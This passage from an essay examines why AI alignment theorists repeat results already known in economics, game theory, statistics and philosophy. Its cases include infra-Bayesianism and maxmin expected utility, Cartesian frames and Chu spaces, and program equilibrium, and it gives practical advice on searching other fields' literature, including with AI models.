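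In February 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried something closer to refereeing. *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* describes their plan to review posts in depth to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. They would ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually write guidelines for an official process. The LessWrong team supported the project but did not run it. One reader worried that authors would find public criticism painful and might stop writing. Shimi answered that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but agreed that notifying authors first would be good policy.

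Jérémy Perret wrote the group's second review, which shows what this kind of reviewing can and can't catch. It covered a research agenda by Abram Demski, who wanted AI systems to learn norms from human feedback without treating any of it as fully reliable. Such a system would need feedback on how to interpret feedback, and further feedback on that, which threatens an infinite regress. Perret summarized the agenda carefully and made some good criticisms. For example, he objected to Demski's main illustration, language, because it has no single correct usage for a system to approach.

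Perret then asked whether the agenda brought anything new, and compared it with value learning, imitation learning, approval-directed learning and rule application, all of which alignment researchers already discuss among themselves. The regress closely resembles the rule-following problem, which philosophers have argued about since Wittgenstein. If every rule needs an interpretation, and every interpretation is a further rule, it is hard to see how anyone follows a rule. The review doesn't mention this problem. The resemblance doesn't make Demski's agenda a reinvention, but a philosopher acting as referee would very likely have pointed it out.

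There was no official review process yet when LessWrong came to review its posts from 2021. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for reviewers, one of the people behind the site wrote that many researchers still wanted more review. He had hesitated to set up an official process because the field had no shared standards of quality and he had no time to maintain the process. He suggested using the annual review as a trial, and members had nominated 88 posts for it.

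Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had often complained about confused or poorly argued alignment work but was not optimistic about this remedy. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all, and to say little about the details. Shah thought that academic referees focus mostly on the details. To judge whether the work is worth doing, they usually just confirm that the problem matters and that the paper isn't repeating what others have said. Checking for novelty is thus a small, routine part of their job. The forum reviewers had no such routine, and few would have known the outside literature well enough to check for novelty.

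Shah had also written that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix these problems. Another commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. Shah agreed but still doubted that reviewers would catch much. The objection seems right about reinvention, because an economist who is a weaker mathematician than the author can still recognize a theorem from a graduate course. But the annual review draws on people who already read LessWrong, so it does little to bring in such an economist.

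### Refereed fields reinvent too

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961) that independent repetition is normal in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 179 cases two people had made the discovery, and in two cases nine people had. Merton pointed out that his own thesis was an example, because a long list of earlier writers had arrived at it separately.

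Merton's cases are only partly relevant. Many of the discoveries came so close together that the second discoverer had little chance to read the first one's work, and many date from before journals routinely used referees. Alignment theorists are accused of repeating work that has been in print for years.

A 1994 paper by Mary Tai in *Diabetes Care*, a refereed medical journal, fits that description much better. Doctors test how a patient handles sugar by measuring blood glucose at intervals after a sweet drink, and they summarize the result as the area under the curve. Tai presented a "mathematical model" for calculating this area. It divides the area into strips between consecutive measurements, treats each strip as a rectangle with a triangle on top, and adds them up. If glucose rises from 100 to 140 over 30 minutes, the rectangle is 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the triangle is half of 30 × 40,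 or 600, for a total of 3,600.

Multiplying 30 by the average of the two readings, 120, gives the same answer. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in a first calculus course. Tai checked her method against areas measured on graph paper and named it after herself. Readers wrote in to identify the rule, and the journal printed their letters, one titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Tai replied that she had worked it out independently in 1981 and had published it because colleagues who used it wanted something to cite.

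The journal presumably chose referees who knew about diabetes, and either they didn't recognize the rule or they didn't mind. An alignment paper can have the same problem, since a machine learning specialist who referees a paper on decision theory may know less of the relevant literature than the author. Tennenholtz's paper on program equilibrium also appeared in a refereed journal, although its result for the prisoner's dilemma repeats Howard's without clearly crediting him.

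Referees can miss a paper's neglect of earlier work, as an example from economics shows. For *You can just review things*, Patel and Chan (2026) spent four months following people who publicly review research without a journal asking them to. One of these reviewers, an economist, complained on Twitter that a paper by Althoff and Reichardt on the economic progress of Black families after slavery cited a closely related paper by Bruce Sacerdote only in passing and didn't describe its findings. The economist said such neglect was very common in the leading economics journals, and more common there than in lower-ranked ones. Patel and Chan found no correction to the published article and no sign that its authors knew of the complaint.

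These cases show that referees don't always prevent reinvention, though they may still reduce it. When a referee recognizes an old result, the author usually revises or withdraws the paper, and outsiders never hear about it. On a forum, every repetition stays online. A fair comparison would need the rate of reinvention in both settings, including the cases that journals stopped, but none of the studies above measured it.

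The history of Slepnev's posts suggests that, of the missing steps, review by an assigned expert would probably have helped, since Tennenholtz had published in a game theory journal and others had built on his work. A required section on related work probably would not have helped, because Slepnev and LaVictoire both searched for earlier work without being required to, but under the wrong name.

Requiring writers to respond to comments might also have helped. In 2012 a reader gave Slepnev a good lead by bringing up the textbook theorem on repeated games, but he didn't have to follow it. A referee who made the same remark could have required him to check whether anyone else had already extended the theorem to programs.

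The lack of referees can explain a good deal about why repeated results stay uncredited for years, and why people who know the older work never hear of the new version. It doesn't explain well why theorists repeat the work. A referee sees a paper only after the author has written it, and an author who expects a referee may search harder but still needs to know what to search for. If Slepnev had sent his first post to a game theory journal in 2009, a referee would probably have pointed him to Tennenholtz within months, but he would already have worked out the copy-checking program on his own.

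## Finding earlier work that uses other words

Slepnev and LaVictoire searched for "quining cooperation" while academics were writing about "program equilibrium", so they found nothing. Mismatches like this are common. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas and colleagues collected the words people spontaneously chose for things in five settings, including text-editing commands and recipes. In every setting, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. If a program recognizes only its designer's favourite word for a command, a new user's first guess will usually fail, and in many common situations it will fail 80 to 90% of the time. They recommended storing many alternative words for each item, and they report in their introduction that this can raise success rates three- to fivefold.

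Specialists probably agree on words more often than these users did, because they read each other's work. But an outsider who hasn't read it is in much the same position as the new user.

Fields can also miss each other's results because they don't cite each other. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called such missed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. Some medical articles reported that these patients tend to have unusually viscous blood. Others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, but the two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson put them together and suggested that fish oil might help. Doctors then tested the idea on 32 patients, giving some fish oil and the others olive oil (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*,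 1989). Swanson welcomed an early report of the trial as support for his method, though in the end only patients without an underlying disease improved.

A good search has to use both words and citations. A reader who followed references from the Raynaud's articles would never have reached the articles on fish oil, but a search for "blood viscosity" could have found both. In the case of program equilibrium, the words didn't match, but following citations from one relevant paper would have led to the rest.

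### One decision rule with several names

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, shares its basic decision rule with an older theory in economics. A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows how the rule works. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a bettor who named its colour wins $90. With 90 balls and a $90 prize, the expected winnings in dollars equal the number of winning balls. If n of the balls are black, the bets are worth:

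| Bet | Expected winnings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | n | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 90 − n | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |

Many people prefer red to black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single estimate of n justifies both choices, since the first requires n to be below 30 and the second requires it to be above 30. Assigning probabilities to the values of n doesn't help, because only the average value of n matters. But a bettor who compares worst cases will make both choices, preferring 30 to 0 in the first and 60 to 30 in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this pattern robust, but mentions experiments in which it was rarer than researchers usually suppose.

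Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Under the independence axiom of standard theory, someone who is indifferent between two bets should stay indifferent when each is mixed, by a coin toss, with the same third bet. The cautious bettor breaks this axiom. Black and yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case, so the bettor is indifferent between them. But a coin toss between black and yellow is worth 30 whatever the urn contains, since half of n plus half of 60 − n is 30, while a coin toss between yellow and yellow is still worth 0 in the worst case.

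Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore kept the axiom only for mixtures with a bet whose value doesn't depend on the unknown facts. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good bets never makes the bettor worse off. They proved that someone's preferences satisfy these and a few standard axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some set of probability distributions, the person ranks each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. The set is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

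The journal version of this paper appeared in 1989, and economists have cited it thousands of times. Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote of their rule, "These ideas are not new," and named the statisticians Cedric Smith, who in 1961 had proposed using an interval of probabilities, and Abraham Wald, who in 1950 had defended a worst-case rule.

The same mathematics now has at least these names:

| Literature | The set of distributions | Choosing by the worst case |
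|---|---|---|
| Economics | Non-unique prior | Maxmin expected utility |
| Statistics and philosophy | Credal set, representor | Gamma-maximin |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Crisp infradistribution | Planning against "Murphy" |

The problem has several names too. Kosoy started from what learning theorists call nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses a learner can consider. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and economists use "ambiguity" for choices under unknown probabilities. The economics paper *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the ambiguity literature to estimation when the statistical model may be wrong, which is close to Kosoy's starting point. In a 2025 talk for SIPTA, the society for research on imprecise probabilities, Milan Studeny pointed out that the "exact games" Schmeidler introduced in 1972 correspond to what that field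 calls coherent lower probabilities.

### What Kosoy and Appel added

Infra-Bayesianism goes beyond this rule in how it handles new information, learning and predictors. The first of these turned out to have a precedent.

Suppose the bettor has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The bets are now effectively on black and on red. The usual approach is to update every distribution in the set separately. The chance of red becomes 30/(30 + n), which is at least one third, so red is worth at least $30. The chance of black becomes n/(30 + n), which may be 0. The bettor now wants to switch to red, even though both bets would have won on yellow and the bettor has learned only that the ball isn't yellow.

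The remedy is to remember two more numbers for each n: the chance of getting this far, (30 + n)/90, and what the bettor would have won on average from the yellow balls, 60 − n. With these included, red is worth 30 + (60 − n), which is 30 at worst, and black is worth n + (60 − n), which is always 60, so the bettor keeps the original bet. Kosoy explained in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP that this is why the general theory uses objects more complicated than sets of distributions.

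Kosoy later acknowledged that the correct update rule was already in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They stated it as a rule about preferences, without these extra numbers, but the result is equivalent. She thinks the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

Here, each hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable. A hypothesis specifies the total and allows any split. The agent has to learn the true total from the traffic.

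To measure how well the agent learns, Kosoy computes the best daily reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis, assuming the worst division. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of earning that much every day. For a broad class of problems, Kosoy's algorithm keeps regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of days, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. The algorithms could still take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast algorithm for a special case and proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means they almost certainly have no fast algorithm.

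The theory also covers some problems in which another party predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only a closed box, or take both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Kosoy and Appel let the hypothesis include every possible prediction, but assign infinite reward to any outcome in which the prediction is false. The worst case is then always a correct prediction. Taking only the closed box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box, as updateless decision theory recommends. The trick seems ad hoc, though Kosoy told Filan that it follows naturally if a hypothesis can rule out an event. The trick fails in a version where the agent sees the contents first and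 the predictor's choice depends on what the agent would do after seeing a full box.

In the opening summary of *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (August 2020), Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) wrote that their theory builds on "imprecise probability". But Kosoy told Filan that she had not read much of that literature when she had the idea and had probably only heard of it vaguely. She and Appel knew the field's name but not all its results. They borrowed the basic rule and said so, but seem to have worked out the update rule themselves.

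Kosoy's later papers connect the work to other fields more explicitly. Her 2024 thesis introduces credal sets with another of Ellsberg's urn puzzles and notes that "non-unique prior" is another name for them. Appel and Kosoy mention imprecise probability only in a footnote and compare their framework mainly with "robust" models in reinforcement learning. They also recognize the setting of a paper about two-player games as a special case of theirs, and improve on that paper's bound for long periods of learning. Kosoy and Pathak credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with a general theory built on such sets. They also explain how their problem differs from related ones. In research on "smoothed adversaries", for instance, the learner already knows the set of distributions, whereas in their problem it has to learn the set.

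The term "imprecise bandits" became "robust bandits". The new name probably helps reinforcement learning specialists find the papers, but someone searching for "infra-Bayesian" could now miss them.

### Cartesian frames and Chu spaces

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames benefited from his finding the older mathematics early. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of choices for an agent, a set of possible environments, and a table that gives the resulting world for each combination of choice and environment. If the agent can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather can be wet or dry, the table has four entries. Garrabrant introduced the theory on the Alignment Forum in October 2020 and used it to ask what an agent can control or observe, and when one agent is part of another.

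Mathematicians had already studied such tables under the name Chu spaces, after Po-Hsiang Chu, whose construction dates from the 1970s. Garrabrant said so and used their theory, which includes several ways of combining two tables into one and a duality that swaps the rows and columns, here exchanging the agent and the environment. The abstract of his later paper with the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild also mentions Chu spaces. A mathematician can therefore see which parts are standard and judge Garrabrant's interpretation separately.

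A search that stops at the first older name can miss work in other fields. Game theorists call a table that maps players' choices to outcomes a game form, and they have their own theory of which outcomes a player can force. An author who had found only the work on Chu spaces might still repeat some of that theory.

### How to search

A search for earlier work should begin by stating the problem without coined terms. For infra-Bayesianism, the statement might be "How should someone choose if they know only that the true probabilities lie in some set?" It should include the main assumptions and the kind of answer wanted, such as a rule, a proof that no such rule exists, or an algorithm. If an author can't write it without forum vocabulary, the problem may not be clear enough to search for yet.

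The next step is to list the fields that would face the same problem. It helps to ask who would lose money or get wrong results by ignoring it. Insurers price risks they have little data on, engineers design for loads they can't predict, and statisticians use models they don't fully trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eleven fields that use imprecise probability, including engineering, psychology and physics. Alignment researchers have published maps of relevant fields, which can save some of this work.

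The author then needs to find the word each field uses for the idea. A textbook, handbook or encyclopedia entry is better for this than a search engine, because it can be browsed by subject. The encyclopedia's entry introduces "credal set" and "representor" in its summary of terminology, and either word leads to a large literature. The entry also describes known difficulties, including one that philosophers call belief inertia. If someone thinks the probability of a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1, updating every distribution in the usual way generally leaves the range at 0 to 1, so they never learn anything. Anyone who proposes reasoning with sets of probabilities needs to know about this problem.

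Similar terms can also refer to different ideas. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their rule matches Wald's worst-case rule but differs from Leonard Savage's "minimax regret", which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. Kosoy's regret differs from Savage's because it measures the shortfall from a guaranteed reward. Working a small example in two theories is a quick way to test whether they match. Ellsberg's urn is enough to show that maxmin expected utility and the basic infra-Bayesian rule agree, and the news about the yellow ball shows where a theory of updating has to add something.

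One relevant paper usually leads to others. Its references lead to earlier work, here from Gilboa and Schmeidler to Smith and Wald, and citation indexes list the later works that cite it. One economics index lists more than 2,400 for Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, far too many to read, so the author has to add a second search term for the part of the problem that still seems new. Searching those works for "updating" would be a natural way to find the 1993 paper. Kosoy thinks the infra-Bayesian formulation has some advantages over the older one, so the work on it wasn't all wasted, but she and Appel could have started from a known rule.

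Finally, the author should ask a specialist. Reading a fifty-page manuscript is a large favour, but many specialists can answer a short question like "What do you call this problem, and where should I start reading?" in a few minutes. People who have written a handbook chapter on the subject are good candidates, since they know its terms and history.

Slepnev might have needed this last step. His problem was easy to state plainly, and game theory was an obvious field to search, but the term "program equilibrium" was so new in 2009 that a textbook might well have left it out.

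A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of novelty unless the author searched for the right terms. Listing the terms and fields searched is more useful than writing that a result is new "to our knowledge", because readers can then notice what is missing. An author who finds an earlier version of a result needn't abandon the paper. The new Alignment Journal, which has Kosoy on its senior editorial board, doesn't always require strict novelty and accepts insightful work that translates or synthesizes existing results.

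### Searching with AI models

AI models have made earlier work much easier to find, since they can match a question to a theorem that shares few words with it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. In a well-known demonstration in October 2025, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney put thousands of queries to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems, as well as partial results on eleven more. An OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. Weil's mistake drew most of the attention, but the literature search was a clear success, since it found solutions to ten problems that Bloom had missed despite knowing the subject well.

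In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported using a Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Most of the candidate solutions they checked were wrong, but they ended up with answers to 13 problems. Five of these solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems had already been solved in the literature. The researchers found it hard to establish that a correct solution was new, and warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone recognizing the source. A model can thus reinvent a result much as a person can, and its user may know even less about where it came from.

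In another case that month, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 281, which looked like one of the clearest examples of an AI solving an open problem. A commenter on Bloom's site pointed out that the answer also follows quickly from two old theorems, one of which Erdős himself had published with Harold Davenport in 1936. Nobody had combined the two, so this is a small example of Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge.

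Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the error rates from January are probably out of date. Alignment theory is a harder test in one respect, because a forum post may contain a loosely defined idea that resembles several older ones, while an Erdős problem is a precise statement that a solution either settles or doesn't. A model may suggest a superficial match, cite a real paper for a result the paper doesn't prove, or invent a reference. Authors should ask the model for the exact theorem and its location, then read it themselves.

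Stating the problem in plain words still helps, because a model given a question full of LessWrong terms may return more LessWrong posts. It also helps to ask what other fields call the problem before asking whether the idea is new. A wrong name wastes a few minutes of searching, but a researcher who is wrongly told the idea is new could stop searching too early.

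## Self-trained researchers and the choice to start afresh

When Slepnev posted his proof about cooperating programs in 2010, he had been studying the logic behind it for four days. A doctoral student in logic or game theory would have done years of reading and had a supervisor to ask. What researchers have read before they start depends partly on their training and partly on choice, because some alignment theorists think it better to work on a problem before looking at the academic literature.

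### Learning without a supervisor

Alignment theory has no standard degree. Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor university. Luke Muehlhauser worked in IT and blogged about the philosophy of religion before he became the Singularity Institute's executive director in 2011. He quit his IT job after the institute accepted him as a visiting fellow, as he mentions in the comments on his essay *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011). The fellowship covered living expenses for a short stay and could lead to a research post. In the essay, he also noted that the institute seemed to employ nobody trained mainly in philosophy, although much of its work belonged to that field.

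Later newcomers had more help. MIRI published a guide to the textbooks it recommended to researchers, and funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund began paying individuals to study or do research on their own. MATS, a fellowship lasting a few months, gives each participant a mentor, seminars and help with research strategy. In 2023 one of its directors described a model of research that starts with reviewing the literature and looking for gaps. But a few months is a short time to learn a second field, and mentors who learned alignment on the forums will mostly know the work discussed there.

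A doctoral supervisor can often tell a student within a minute that an idea already has a name, and who has written about it. According to Muehlhauser, someone who knows philosophy may be no smarter or more creative than an outsider, but knows what to look for and which words to use. In 2016, Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's output with that of an unsupervised graduate student, which suggests that it saw a similar gap.

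A doctorate in another subject doesn't fill this gap. LaVictoire and Critch both have doctorates in mathematics, yet LaVictoire searched for the work on program equilibrium and didn't find it. A count of alignment theorists with doctorates would therefore be a poor measure of how likely they are to repeat earlier work, unless it also recorded their subjects.

### The argument for working first and reading later

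The case for starting afresh has four premises:

1. Existing fields ask different questions from the ones that matter for alignment.
2. Their tools were made for those questions and fit the alignment questions badly.
3. People who read the literature first become anchored to it, which means they start from its concepts and adjust them too little.
4. Finding the few useful results takes longer than working them out again.

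Nate Soares relied mainly on the first two. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not naturally fit computer science's established methods. He hoped that some deep problems remained unsolved because they suited those methods badly, and that they might not be especially hard. In his view, MIRI's most interesting results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". A later LessWrong post, *Deflationism isn’t the solution to philosophy’s woes*, makes a similar argument about philosophy, but concedes that most internet communities that think they outperform an academic field are crazy or stupid.

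In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky criticized philosophers for using notions like "possible world" without explaining what happens in a mind that considers one. An AI programmer needs that explanation, because a program can't use a concept until someone has specified how to represent it. He also complained that philosophers compile arguments without settling them, and that he would have to search the whole field to find the useful parts. In a 2011 exchange with Muehlhauser, he said that he had invented his own theory of ethics as his work on AI required it, and had looked up the nearest philosophical positions only afterwards. None quite suited his purpose, and he thought some ideas were easier to reinvent than to look up and modify.

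### Muehlhauser's case for scholarship

Muehlhauser wanted LessWrong authors to read and cite more, but he accepted much of this argument. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (Muehlhauser, 2011) says that even philosophers with a scientific outlook anchor on traditional ideas and adjust them, when they should start again from cognitive science and physics. He thought the best way to use philosophy was to ask someone who already knew it which works were worth reading. Yet he told authors to use standard terms, and warned that anyone who can't find much relevant work almost certainly hasn't looked hard enough.

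In *Costs and Benefits of Scholarship* (2011), he reported that finding and reading or skimming 90% of the literature on machine ethics, a small and recent field, had taken him about 40 hours, and that a single book summarized most of what mattered. No such book existed for the neuroscience of desire. Besides the time this took, he listed as a drawback that some subjects make people think worse, and his candidates included theology and most analytic philosophy.

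Muehlhauser's best example of what reading can add is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants a diamond and chooses box A, when the diamond is in box B. He introduced the word "volition" for the sense in which the person wants box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had precise terms for this. In their terms, the person wants the diamond as an end but is mistaken about the means. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting such mistakes and for growing up further together, which is a different process because it could change the ends themselves.

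The older literature also contains objections. Muehlhauser mentioned the philosopher David Sobel, who argued in 1994 that one person may be unable to be fully informed about all the lives they could lead. For example, someone who knows every alternative may be unable to appreciate a life whose value depends on not knowing them. This is a problem for any proposal that relies on what people would want if they knew more, and Yudkowsky could have addressed it from the start.

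Muehlhauser was less sure about publishing. He first argued that the institute should write for journals, partly because academics would then criticize its ideas. In April 2011, his *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* listed arguments against it: essays on websites seemed to have had more influence, papers were expensive to produce, journals disliked novelty, and it was easier to work with academics who already knew the system. One commenter supported the point about influence by citing a Rutgers philosophy dissertation that named Yudkowsky, Mill and Rawls as its inspirations and discussed Yudkowsky the most, which shows that academics sometimes read the institute's work. Another replied that revising a paper for referees usually makes it much better, and that referees stop authors from describing earlier work selectively. This argument concerns whether the institute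 had read academic work.

### Testing the premises

Alignment theorists do sometimes ask different questions. One of the MIRI papers Soares was defending was about online learning, in which a program makes predictions one after another and improves as it receives the answers. MIRI wanted to predict the results of long computations, so an answer could arrive after any delay. A reviewer wrote that the existing framework for delayed feedback would have been "completely sufficient", and asked why the paper didn't use the standard method, which gives more weight to predictors that have done well so far.

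Soares replied that the paper contained an example where this method fails. The outcomes in the example depend on fair coins. Whenever a coin comes up heads, the method wrongly treats 1 as the nearly certain answer, and whenever it comes up tails, it wrongly treats 0 as nearly certain. Giving less weight to older results doesn't help. So the two problems did differ, but MIRI's authors could show this only because they knew the standard method. More reading would still have helped them. Soares admitted that their notation was more unusual than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield", and another reviewer couldn't tell whether the proof was complicated because the problem required it or because they didn't know the literature.

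Judging a field's questions without having read its work is risky. Yudkowsky once wrote that he had never heard of a central repository of reductionist philosophy of mind. Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers worked in that tradition, which goes back to W. V. Quine in the 1960s. He thought much of their work was of little use, but he had spent thousands of hours reading it.

The premise about tools is weaker, because Soares's own examples of fruit on strange branches all depend on tools that academics had developed. One example is the "grain of truth" problem. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn about each other over a long game end up playing close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition is hard to meet for a large class of strategies, because a player who reasons about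 every strategy in the class may end up using one outside it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a suitable class in 2016 using "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that themselves consult the devices. The solution was unusual, but the problem came from game theory, and they had to know the literature to recognize it as open.

FairBot is an even more awkward case, because Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had used the proliferation of modal logics, the logics of necessity and possibility, to illustrate what was wrong with philosophy. Five years later, Barasz and colleagues analysed FairBot with provability logic, which is a modal logic, and used Saul Kripke's possible-worlds models to work out how such programs play. Their result is consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint, since the box symbol in provability logic has the kind of exact meaning he had asked for.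 But a newcomer who skipped modal logic because of the essay would have missed the tool that worked for FairBot.

Some experimental evidence supports the premise about anchoring. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw. Students who had seen a sample design with a straw were more likely to include one anyway. But research takes much longer than a design exercise, which gives people time to notice that they are copying. Muehlhauser's counterexample was Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation built on philosophers' accounts of counterfactuals.

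FairBot is also the best evidence that ignorance can help, because Slepnev did not yet know of game theorists' work when he came up with something they lacked. If he had read Tennenholtz first, he might have refined the copy-checking program instead. But van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had read Tennenholtz and still moved beyond comparing text.

Updateless decision theory may be another case. In the comments on *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, a professional philosopher, whom other readers identified as David Chalmers, said that this theory and Yudkowsky's related "timeless" theory together made up one of the two main LessWrong contributions that he knew of. Elsewhere he wrote that isolation "usually leads to mistakes and reinventions, but it also leads to new ideas". He had sent Yudkowsky's paper on the timeless theory to five leading decision theorists, and those who replied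 had clearly not grasped the main idea, which he blamed on the paper's lack of clarity. Someone who develops an idea away from a field must later explain it to people in that field, and the argument that reinventing takes less effort omits this work.

### Whether alignment researchers build on one another

People who start afresh instead of building on academic work may also not build on each other's work. In 2023 Soares complained on LessWrong that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that adding Wentworth did not speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano, and that Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of any of them. He made an exception for pairs such as Kosoy and Appel. If every approach needs thirty years of work by its founder, recruiting more founders can't produce a solution sooner than thirty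 years after the first one started.

Soares didn't think anyone was doing anything particularly wrong. The space of possible approaches is large, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and each new person's intuition tends to point in a new direction. Some readers agreed that the problem came from the subject itself but were less worried. One assumed that success takes a random time averaging thirty years, rather than a fixed thirty, with the same chance of success every year. Ten people working independently would then produce the first success after three years on average, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly.

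The calculation is right, but it depends on their attempts being independent. If several people unknowingly follow a path that economists abandoned decades ago, their failures are linked, and adding more people helps much less. Another reader guessed that the field was still sparsely explored, because in a crowded field even very productive researchers routinely find that someone has already explored their ideas. But researchers find this out only if they check, so if they rarely report it, they may just not be checking.

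Other replies blamed incentives and culture. One commenter thought that alignment researchers could have understood agency several years sooner by building on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, but that inventing one's own formalism was more fun and earned more votes on the forum. Academics have to build on earlier work to get published, whether or not they enjoy it. The claim about Friston is speculative, but the point about votes fits how the forum works. Another commenter saw the opposite pressure from funding, and said that most newcomers believe, correctly, that they must fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid. Both could be true if newcomers copy an established alignment researcher's agenda and that researcher ignores academic work.

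### When to derive first

The cases above suggest that authors should find out what a field contains, which usually takes no more than a few hours, before deciding how much of it to read. If the question is precise and someone may already have answered it, as with a theorem about a known kind of game, it makes sense to read first. If the question is still vague, or the literature is large and seems to be about something else, an author can try deriving an answer for a week or two, write it down with its assumptions, and then read before building on it. Writing the attempt down gives some protection against anchoring and makes it easier to compare with the literature later. Muehlhauser's 40 hours would be far fewer with today's models, so authors should read first more often than in 2011.

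Under this rule, a week can easily turn into three years, especially if other people start using the new terms. Authors who have grown attached to their own version will also be tempted to treat every difference from the old one as an improvement. Setting a date for the reading helps with the delay. The attachment is harder to overcome, and an author may need to ask someone else to compare the two versions.

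## Literature reviews, surveys and newsletters

A good literature review can save an author most of the work of finding what to read. Alignment researchers have written surveys, newsletters and maps of their field for more than a decade. Almost all of these cover work by other alignment researchers, which helps people on the same forums avoid repeating each other. Very few cover what other fields know, which is what an author needs to find out whether an economist solved the problem in 1993.

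### Surveys and a dataset

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote one of the earliest surveys, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. MIRI issued the survey as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it about a year later. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted proposals into changes to society (such as regulation), outside constraints on an AI system (such as confining it), and ways of designing the system to be safe. They covered more work from outside the field than most later surveys do, including machine ethics, in which philosophers and computer scientists had debated whether to give machines moral rules or let them learn from experience.

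*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) is a collection of references that Everitt, Lea and Hutter intended to be accessible and up to date. It covers ways of thinking about AGI, predictions of when it will arrive, safety problems, design ideas and public policy. They worked at the Australian National University and published the review at IJCAI, a large AI conference, so academics could find and cite it easily. A collection like this goes out of date within a few years unless someone revises it. In 2021 another reviewer still recommended it to newcomers, but warned them about its age.

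*AI Alignment* (2023), a much larger survey by Ji and colleagues, is organized around four aims for AI systems: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Its main chapters cover training systems on feedback, keeping them reliable when conditions change, checking them and governing them. It is a good introduction to aligning current models, but it has no chapter on agent foundations, so someone with a new theory of idealized agents would learn little here about earlier versions of it.

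In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues, whose analysis divided the field into five clusters, used a less laborious method. They collected alignment posts and papers with software and released the dataset for others to build on. They also trained a classifier on the alignment articles and found that it could identify relevant papers they had missed. Such a classifier is best at finding papers that already sound like alignment research, so it would probably have missed Howard's 1988 paper on programs that recognize their own copies.

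### Yearly reviews and a weekly newsletter

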